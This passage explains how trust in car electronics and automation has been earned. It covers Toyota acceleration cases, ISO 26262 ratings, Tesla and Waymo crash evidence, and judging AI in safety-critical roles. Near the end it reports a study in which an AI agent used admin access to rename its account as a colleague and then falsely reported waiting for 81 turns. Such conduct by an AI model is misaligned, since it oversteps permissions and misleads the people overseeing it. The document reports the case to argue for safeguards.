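Brakes can also seem to fail when they haven't. In many cars, the engine creates the vacuum that makes the brake pedal easy to press. With the throttle wide open, the engine creates almost no new vacuum, and each pump of the pedal uses up some of what is left. NHTSA found that a Camry with no vacuum left could still brake at 0.25 g from 30 miles per hour with the throttle open to 35 degrees, if the driver pressed the pedal with 112 pounds of force. At that rate, the car takes about 37 metres to stop, around three times as far as in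 a normal emergency stop. NASA noted that some drivers didn't know that pumping would weaken the brakes, or that they could safely shift into neutral.

Several causes probably produced the same kind of complaint. The Department of Transportation counted trapped and sticking pedals as established causes. Pedal error probably explains many of the remaining crashes, but NASA thought nobody could say how many, and a software failure remains possible in some of them. The complaints don't show how often each cause was responsible. A plaintiff's lawyer told the Oklahoma jury that complaints rose by 400% after Toyota introduced electronic throttles. NASA found no consistent increase across models at that point, but it did find clear jumps after publicity.

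*Brake override* works in nearly all these cases. It cuts engine power whenever the driver presses the brake, even if the accelerator is down. It would help if a floor mat trapped the accelerator or the throttle stuck, provided that it didn't run in the same software task that had failed. A driver who never pressed the brake would get no benefit from it. Toyota began making it standard after the recalls, and the government announced in 2011 that it would propose requiring it on all cars.

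### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

The Camry's software predates ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, first published in 2011. The standard starts with hazards rather than components. For each hazard, engineers choose a driving situation and rate how severe the harm could be, how likely the car is to be in that situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

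| Factor | Highest rating | Next | Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity: how badly it could hurt someone | S3, life-threatening or fatal | S2, severe, survival probable | S1, light to moderate |
| Exposure: how much of the driving time the situation takes up | E4, over 10% | E3, 1 to 10% | E2, under 1% |
| Controllability: how many drivers could prevent the harm | C3, under 90% | C2, 90 to 99% | C1, 99% or more |

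(There is also an E1 rating for very rare situations, and a zero rating for each factor.) Together, the three ratings give an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A, the least demanding, to D. Anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. The standard prints the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

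Suppose a car waiting at a crossing, 5 metres from a pedestrian, accelerates by itself at 4 metres per second squared. If the driver starts braking after $t$ seconds, at 8 metres per second squared, the car travels $2t^2$ metres before braking and another $t^2$ while stopping. The total, $3t^2$, is under 5 metres only if $t$ is less than 1.3 seconds. The car could run the pedestrian over, so severity is S3. Waiting close to pedestrians might take up a few percent of driving time, so exposure is E3. Many startled drivers would need more than 1.3 seconds, so a cautious engineer chooses C3. The three numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

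The result is sensitive to judgements on which reasonable people differ.

| Situation | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting at a crossing (S3, E3) | A | B | C |
| Any town driving with people nearby (S3, E4) | B | C | D |

Describing the situation more broadly raises the exposure class to E4 and the level to D. A team that wanted a lower level could divide town driving into many narrow situations, each rare. The standard warns against this, but an assessor should still check for it.

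Controllability is the same as the operator's coverage, and the experiments on surprised pilots suggest caution in estimating it. A C2 rating nominally means a controllability of at least 90%. Under the standard, a test in which all 20 drivers cope is sufficient support for that rating, although it demonstrates a controllability of about 85% with 95% confidence.

The level then determines how much work the engineers must do. The standard sets a target of less than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour for ASIL D and less than $10^{-7}$ for ASIL C. At the stricter target, a million cars driving 400 hours a year would have up to four such failures annually. **These targets cover only random hardware faults, not software failures.** For software, the standard prescribes methods such as reviews, coding rules and tests, with more of them at higher levels. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully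 state that its throttle control meets the ASIL D hardware target even if every copy contains a programming mistake.

This is defensible, because no one could have tested the software to $10^{-8}$. "ASIL D" describes how dangerous the hazard is and how carefully the developers were supposed to work, but a buyer or manager who hears the term may easily mistake it for a measured failure rate of the whole system.

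The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) also influences the architecture. *EGAS Architecture Concept* describes the three-level design as suitable up to ASIL B, and two processing channels, each with its own diagnostics, as preferable for C and D. Texas Instruments, which makes processors for such systems, says the three levels may also be used outside engine control, but only if designers first check that they suit the new application.

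### Brakes and steering by wire

Shutting down after a fault is little use for brakes or steering, because a moving car is not safe without them. In 2001 Mercedes introduced Sensotronic Brake Control, which it developed with Bosch. The pedal sent an electrical signal to a computer, and a pump and valves produced the braking pressure. If the electronics failed, a hydraulic connection still linked the pedal to the front brakes, but the driver had to press further and harder.

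In May 2004, Mercedes recalled about 680,000 cars because the system could switch to this fallback. Another large recall, partly for the same brakes, followed in 2005, and the company soon returned to conventional hydraulics in the E-Class. Cars using the fallback could still stop, but a driver who first feels the long, heavy pedal in an emergency may not know that the brakes still work. Mercedes evidently did not consider the fallback good enough for regular use.

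Brake-by-wire survived in a different form in hybrids and electric cars. These cars have to divide braking between the motor and the friction brakes, so most of them process the pedal input electronically. As of 2026 this kind of brake-by-wire is common, usually with a hydraulic backup between the pedal and the wheels. Brakes with an electric motor at each wheel and no fluid are only beginning to enter production.

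Steer-by-wire is rarer. Infiniti sold it from 2013 with a clutch that could reconnect the steering wheel mechanically. Tesla's Cybertruck, which went on sale in 2023, has no mechanical backup, and neither do the newer systems from Nio and Lexus. They rely on duplicate motors, sensors and power supplies, so their safety depends on the duplicates having few causes of failure in common.

These systems still have a short record. If 50,000 cars drove 400 hours a year for two years without losing their steering, the 40 million hours would support a claim of no more than about $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour, which is more than seven times the hardware target for ASIL D. The same actuators also carry out commands from driver assistance systems, so more and more software depends on them.

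### What earned the trust

Fleet data provide the clearest link between trust and safety, and stability control is the best example. Cars that had it crashed less, in the ways engineers had predicted. The same kind of data were less favorable for anti-lock brakes, which spread to most new cars anyway. Buyers and car makers accepted them because of test-track results and advertising, before anyone knew whether they saved lives.

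Most of the other reasons for trust have some connection with safety, but no one has measured it in crashes.

| Reason for trust | Link to safety | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow function | A monitor can calculate how much torque is too much | Doesn't help if both pedal sensors agree on a false reading |
| Mechanical fallback | Tests showed that brakes can hold back an open throttle | Drivers may not know how to use it, and a new system can make it worse |
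| Checkable specification | Engineers can compare the software with a written limit | Somebody has to check, and the code has to be readable |
| Recalls | They remove a known fault from every repaired car | They can't remove a fault nobody has identified |
| Liability | It makes hidden defects expensive | A verdict may be wrong about the cause |

After fleet data, recalls provide the best grounds for trust. A floor mat that can't reach the pedal can't trap it, so the benefit is clear without a crash study. But recalls depend on manufacturers reporting defects promptly. The government fined Toyota nearly $16.4 million for telling NHTSA too late about the floor mats and sticking pedals, according to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into misleading statements about these defects.

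Lawsuits over unintended acceleration cost Toyota more than a billion dollars. Other manufacturers must have noticed, but no study shows that their software improved as a result. The lawsuits also gave independent engineers access to the source code for more than a year. Few owners could have arranged that access, and without it the weaknesses in the Camry's monitoring might never have become public.

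Sales measure only whether buyers accept a car, not whether they have good reason to trust it. WardsAuto reported that Toyota's US sales fell by just 0.4% in 2010, the year of the recalls and the congressional hearings. The whole market grew by about 11% that year, so some buyers went elsewhere. Most of those who stayed with Toyota had bought their cars before NASA published its findings in February 2011, and until then nobody outside the company could have told them whether the throttle software was sound.

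## Cars that a driver must supervise and cars without a driver

An electronic throttle or brake carries out a driver's commands, but driving automation chooses the speed and path itself, so it can cause a crash even when every part of the car works. It also takes over much of the driver's work, and the remaining duties differ greatly between products that feel similar to use.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three matter most for deciding how far to rely on a car.

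| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects mistakes | Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving |
| 3 | Drives, in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request | Mercedes' Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives, in limited conditions, and stops by itself if it has to | Nothing | Waymo's taxis |

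The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car may go for weeks without a mistake, but its driver is still responsible for watching for mistakes and correcting them.

### Harm without a malfunction

On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at a junction when a driverless Waymo taxi arrived and stopped as an officer instructed. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the taxi rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The software apparently stopped following the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight, although nothing in the car had broken.

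ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL ratings, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Engineers call its subject the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the specification or in performance, such as a camera that can't see far enough in fog. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

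An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the car's specification did not provide for pedestrians who cross outside crossings, and the software kept changing its classification of her, discarding her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The test driver, who was supposed to catch such mistakes, had been looking at a phone.

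The standard also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, so a manufacturer of a Level 2 system has to plan for drivers who stop watching, and can't just forbid inattention in the manual.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 divide driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the software or restricting the conditions in which the system may operate, and they search for unknown ones with simulations and test drives. They may release the car when the remaining risk from both kinds is acceptable, but the standard sets no general figure for acceptable risk.

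Unknown scenarios are the hardest to address. Suppose the software mishandles a certain arrangement of traffic cones, which a car encounters once per 10 million miles. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year would encounter it every 740 years. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*), so it would encounter the cones about every two and a half weeks. A large fleet therefore reveals problems that testers miss, but those problems occur on public roads.

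### Drivers who watch and still crash

In a Level 2 car, the driver is the main defence against these weaknesses. Trent Victor and colleagues tested that defence in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised a car that reliably steered and kept its distance. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to act to avoid.

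Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, and explicit instructions about the system's limits and the drivers' duties did not prevent this. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car did. The drivers were looking at the obstacle but did not understand in time that they had to act, which is a different problem from that of the volunteers who failed to notice the gorilla. Half an hour of good performance was enough to make the drivers expect the car to act, despite their instructions.

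A follow-up study, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021), found that the drivers who crashed were slower at every step of the response, and that only drivers who reported high trust crashed. Making people hold the wheel did not help. In the study by Merritt and colleagues, by contrast, how well people calibrated their trust hardly predicted how many failures they caught. One reason for the difference may be that the drivers were asked how much they trusted the car to avoid this particular object, and people who have just hit something may explain it by saying that they trusted the car.

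The setting may also have raised the crash rate, since people on a test track may assume that the experimenters won't let them get hurt. But the result is consistent with a simulator study of ordinary hazards, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, in which drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving themselves, and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers in manual control acted before a hazard had fully developed.

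### Investigations and a verdict against Tesla

The NTSB has investigated several fatal crashes with Tesla's Autopilot. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Model S drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway. A Model 3 did almost the same in Delray Beach in 2019, about ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Model X steered into a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour while the driver apparently played a game on his phone. The board blamed both inattention caused by overreliance and Tesla's design, which let drivers disengage from driving and use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for.

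The board can only make recommendations. NHTSA can order recalls, but it closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering function. A consultancy, Quality Control Systems, sued for the data and found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records. Counting a car's crashes before the installation but only some of its miles makes its earlier crash rate look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after the installation. The official 40% had no basis, and the 59% isn't a sound estimate either, because the cars with complete records were an unusual group with few crashes.

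NHTSA closed a second investigation in April 2024. In 211 of the crashes it examined, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. The agency opened another inquiry into whether that fix was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

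In October 2025 the agency turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets but is still Level 2. The investigation covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (Xinhua, 2025). In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency had 62 complaints by December, and that many drivers in accidents said the car had behaved erratically without warning. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly US crashes in partly redacted federal records.

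Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and they must be ready to intervene. Critics reply that the name "full self-driving" implies the opposite. California regulators took a similar view of "Autopilot", and Tesla avoided a licence suspension there by dropping the term from its marketing.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo and the driver responsible for the rest. The driver was using Autopilot and had his foot on the accelerator when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a junction, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The jury found fault with the design and the warnings, and unlike the Toyota jury in Oklahoma, it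 didn't need to find that any software had malfunctioned.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

A Level 2 system could still reduce deaths overall if it prevented enough ordinary crashes. The insurers' research institutes have looked for that benefit in two brands (IIHS, 2024).

The first analysis used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, brought no further reduction. Results for BMWs were similar. But the claims don't show whether the system was in use or what kind of road the car was on, so a large number of low-speed bumps could have hidden a benefit on motorways.

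Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports of the kinds of crashes that partial automation should prevent. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist initially appeared to help. Rogues with the system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than unequipped cars, while Rogues with everything except the lane centring had 54% fewer.

The extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, though, where few people use the system and it often cannot centre the car. The difference was also greatest in the dark. Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which alone reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. Better headlights, or more careful buyers, probably explain much of the apparent effect. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

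The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. Still, their results contrast with those for automatic emergency braking. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, it halves rear-end crashes when combined with a warning, and versions that recognise pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close and gives the driver nothing to supervise.

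For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, about nine times the distance it gave for the average US driver. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and the average US car is older than the average Tesla. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, analysed earlier Tesla reports in which cars with Autopilot on appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas with only the basic safety features active. After he adjusted for the share of motorway driving, the difference was 10%.

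### Attention cameras

The earliest Level 2 cars checked on the driver by measuring force on the steering wheel. Drivers could easily pass this check without looking at the road, and some hung weights on the wheel to fool it. Newer cars often use an infrared camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes and sets off a warning if the driver looks away for a few seconds. Since July 2026 the European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars, with or without automation.

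Victor's experiments provide good evidence that reminders change where people look. But a camera that detects a driver reading a message would miss the 21 drivers who crashed, because they were looking at the object they hit.

Drivers also adapt to whatever the system measures. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS and her colleagues gave 14 people a Tesla for a month. The participants drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, which at the time monitored their hands on the wheel, and set off 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and learned to time their other activities around the warnings. Serious warnings can therefore become less frequent even if drivers are no more attentive.

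Whether driver-monitoring cameras prevent crashes remains largely unmeasured. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways, uses one. In early 2024 two Fords with BlueCruise on hit stationary cars at night, and three people died. NHTSA widened its investigation to about 129,000 cars in January 2025. The two crashes show that the camera doesn't prevent every crash, but not that it is useless. Researchers could measure how much it helps by comparing crash rates in otherwise identical cars before and after a manufacturer activates the camera by software update, though mostly only manufacturers have the necessary data.

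Until such results exist, an employer whose staff drive Level 2 cars shouldn't count on the camera to do more than keep their eyes forward. If about a quarter of drivers fail to act on an obstacle they are looking at, drivers will respond to that hazard at most about three times in four, however good the camera is.

### Ten seconds to take over

A Level 3 system allows the driver to read or watch a film, so the driver needs time to resume driving. The *time budget* is the time between the request to take over and when the car reaches a situation it can't handle.

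UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside North America apply, sets the rules for automated lane keeping on motorways. The car must issue a takeover request early enough for a safe handover, and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, and it should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The original version, adopted in 2020, allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130.

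| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Further distance to stop | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | about 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

Few car sensors can reliably identify an obstacle half a kilometre away. Ten seconds' notice therefore suits events the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway on its map. If a hazard is sudden, such as another car cutting in, the regulation requires the automation to brake or swerve. This is the main difference from Level 2, where the driver must respond to such hazards. The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive, using signs such as blinking and head movements.

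Ten seconds isn't enough for everyone. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when there was no urgency. A driver who grabs the wheel after five seconds may also need longer to understand the traffic. If a driver responds too slowly, the regulation relies on the car to stop in its lane, which is reasonable in a traffic jam but dangerous on a fast motorway.

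Few manufacturers have sold Level 3 systems. Honda leased about 100 cars with one in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for traffic jams up to 60 kilometres per hour and later for speeds up to 95, and also offered it in Nevada and California. In January 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs, and the German press reported that BMW would also drop its version from the 7 Series. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use on specified roads only. Level 3 appears to have almost disappeared from the private car market in Europe and the United States, while manufacturers are improving Level 2 systems, which still rely on the driver's attention.

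### Waymo's crash record

Without a driver, the question becomes whether the software crashes less than the people it replaces. Waymo has by far the longest public record. Its most recent peer-reviewed comparison, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and 11 types of crash. (Trent Victor, who by then worked for Waymo, is one of the authors.)

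Waymo reports that crashes with other vehicles at junctions that led to a reported injury were 96% rarer for its driverless cars than for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 87 to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% rarer, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were 82% rarer. Human Progress puts the reduction in single-vehicle crashes at 93%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by three IIHS researchers, followed in July 2026 as an outside check. They used federal crash reports from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, but relied on the company for the mileage. Operators must report even trivial contacts, while people don't report many of their own crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included doubtful cases,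 which raises Waymo's crash count.

| Crashes | Waymo's count | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side or angle collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle ran into Waymo's rear | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
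| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The total is convincing, but the evidence for pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker. Three cyclist crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's figure of 82% covers only crashes with injuries, so it doesn't contradict this result. The advantage also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report.

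Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the problem of mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, whichever company runs the cars. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path and crashes involving a single vehicle each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the driverless car was the one behind about an eighth as often as expected from human driving. These results fit Waymo's, though nearly all the driverless crashes in the data come from Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its taxi service.

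Jang also found two problems with the federal data. The operators write the crash descriptions, and a language model using these texts identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Anyone who judges fault from the descriptions may therefore blame the company too little. Injury rates per crash are also misleading, because about half of the driverless cars in crashes had no occupants who could be injured. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap in these rates between driverless and human-driven cars.

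### Which human, and how many deaths

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or racing. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a service "safe". If such driving caused half of all human crashes but accounted for few of the miles, leaving it out would roughly halve the human rate and double Waymo's relative rate from 0.32 to about 0.64. Waymo's crash rate would then be about 36% lower than the human rate, instead of 68% lower.

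The age of the cars seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall, and 90% less frequent than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes in their 50 million miles. They were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

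Waymo has since driven much further, and reports more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had (Waymo, 2026). According to Alvarez, that is 45 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three when 48 were expected. If the benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 82 to 99%, so the result for serious injuries is strong. But the category combines deaths with injuries that people survive.

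At least two fatal crashes in 2025 involved Waymo cars. A speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of another Waymo. At the human rate, about five fatal crashes would be expected in the 220 million miles. If Waymo cars had only these two, the interval for their rate would run from 0.05 to 1.5 times the human rate, which is too wide to show that driverless cars prevent deaths. Other people apparently caused both crashes, which favours Waymo, but the human rate also includes many fatal crashes that someone else caused.

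### The same fault in every car

A software fault affects the whole fleet, unlike a human driver's bad habits. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio because its software slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not always stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026).

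On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather. This is an advantage over a conventional recall, which has to wait for owners to visit a garage. In Bishop's terms, the delay before a repair was almost zero. But his argument also requires repairs to succeed, and Waymo's repairs failed on motorways.

Waymo first stopped motorway trips in May 2026, after its cars had entered closed construction zones. In June it recalled 3,871 cars over at least 13 incidents (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). It resumed motorway service in the summer, but its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One taxi used the hard shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing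 the traffic. California barred Waymo from its motorways, calling the service an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped motorway trips nationwide. On 19 November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and at the end of the month it still had no permanent fix.

None of the incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they would hardly have changed Waymo's crash statistics. Those statistics were good evidence about safety on surface streets, but they had little to do with the motorways to which the company had extended its service. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study include no motorway driving, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only.

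School buses are a second case of a repair that may not have worked. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most violations came after the update. Waymo has shown that it can measure crashes well, but crash data don't include cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

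A support team large enough for ordinary days may also be far too small when one event affects many cars at once. Waymo's staff don't steer cars remotely, but they respond to requests for help when a car encounters an unclear situation. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large area of San Francisco. So many cars requested confirmation at once that some waited in the junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

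### The companies' case and the critics' case

Waymo's best argument is the number of crashes its cars avoid. It publishes its mileage, counts crashes regardless of fault, and has submitted its methods to peer review. It also describes its recalls as "standard steps" in improving the technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That description is partly fair, because US law requires a recall for any safety defect even if the company has already repaired every car, so a cautious company may file more recalls than a careless one. When a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car in January 2026, the company said that the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. The comparison comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver, and federal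 investigators were still examining the crash in November.

The critics' most serious points concern what the comparison leaves out. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars keep to city roads the company has already mapped. According to The Verge Today, blocked junctions and delays to fire engines rarely appear in the federal data, although a delayed ambulance can lead to a death. Some critics also reject the benchmark and think society should compare driverless cars with a careful driver or the best available public transport.

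On city streets where Waymo has driven for years, the evidence supports a passenger placing more trust in the car than in an average driver, and most of the critics' objections don't change that. A city official must also consider blocked fire engines and repeated faults. Neither should assume the same is true on motorways, in a new city with snow, or of another company's cars.

Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition that cites three videos to allege that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones. Tesla has data from many miles of supervised driving, but a person was there to correct the software. Outsiders would need the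 new service's driverless mileage by city and month to compare it with human drivers, and no national rule requires operators to report that.

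## Judging AI systems in safety-critical roles

A driverless taxi company can count its miles and crashes, but most other AI systems that hospitals, utilities and software companies want to rely on have no such record, so an assessor has to look harder at how they work and how people use them. Many are *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A *language model* is a learned system that produces text. A *language-model agent* uses a language model to choose an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, and then to choose the next one based on the result.

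Trust in conventional controllers depended on six conditions: a specification to check against, a fixed version, a known operating domain, failures that were unrelated across copies, a checker simpler than the controller, and the same behaviour in tests and in use. Real controllers often did not fully meet these conditions. For instance, every 2005 Camry with the same engine software had the same programming mistakes. But engineers could usually find out how far a controller was from meeting them, which is harder with a learned system.

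### Saying what the system should do

An engine monitor can compare the torque with a limit because the limit is a number. Nobody can write a comparable definition of a pedestrian, or of a bleed in a brain scan. Developers use a large set of labelled examples instead, and if the set leaves out some kind of case, the system's correct behaviour in those cases is unspecified. Written limits can still be set on the effects of an output. For example, a hospital can require that no scan wait more than an hour for a radiologist because of a model's score.

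An agent's specification is often just the user's request. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, and then start a server with it. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A request in ordinary language rarely lists everything that is off limits, so Wang and colleagues favour a *task contract* fixed before the agent starts. The contract can state the goal, the conditions that must stay true, the permitted actions and the budget. If it had prohibited changes to user accounts, ordinary software could have blocked the renaming.

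Narrowing a task makes it easier to specify, but can also make a model leave out things that matter. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent problem in 8% of cases, and the best of the four models did so in 53%.

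Shin then ran 24 of the cases on three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the urgent finding in nearly every valid response, though only nine of GPT-5's cases were usable with the ordinary nodule instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade it. The cases came from templates and other language models did the scoring, so the percentages may not hold in a hospital. The models differed enough that an assessor should test the specific model being considered.

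An AI model asked about a lung nodule can follow its instructions and still mislead its users by not mentioning a collapsed lung. A conventional nodule detector also ignores collapsed lungs, but its users know that it looks only for nodules. A fluent report on a nodule can give the impression that somebody has examined the whole scan. The specification for a narrow role should therefore name the hazards outside its task that the system must report, and the tests should include them.

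### Where it works and which version is running

A thermometer was enough to keep the frost-prone controller within safe conditions. Some limits of a learned system are just as easy to check, such as the type of scanner or the patient's age. But a model may also go wrong on an image for reasons nobody has identified, and no instrument measures how far a case is from the training examples in the ways that matter. Statistical detectors of unusual inputs help, but they miss some. Free text is the hardest input to check, because a user can type anything. The practical answer is to narrow the input by using a form with fixed fields instead of a chat box, and ordinary software to reject values outside the tested range.

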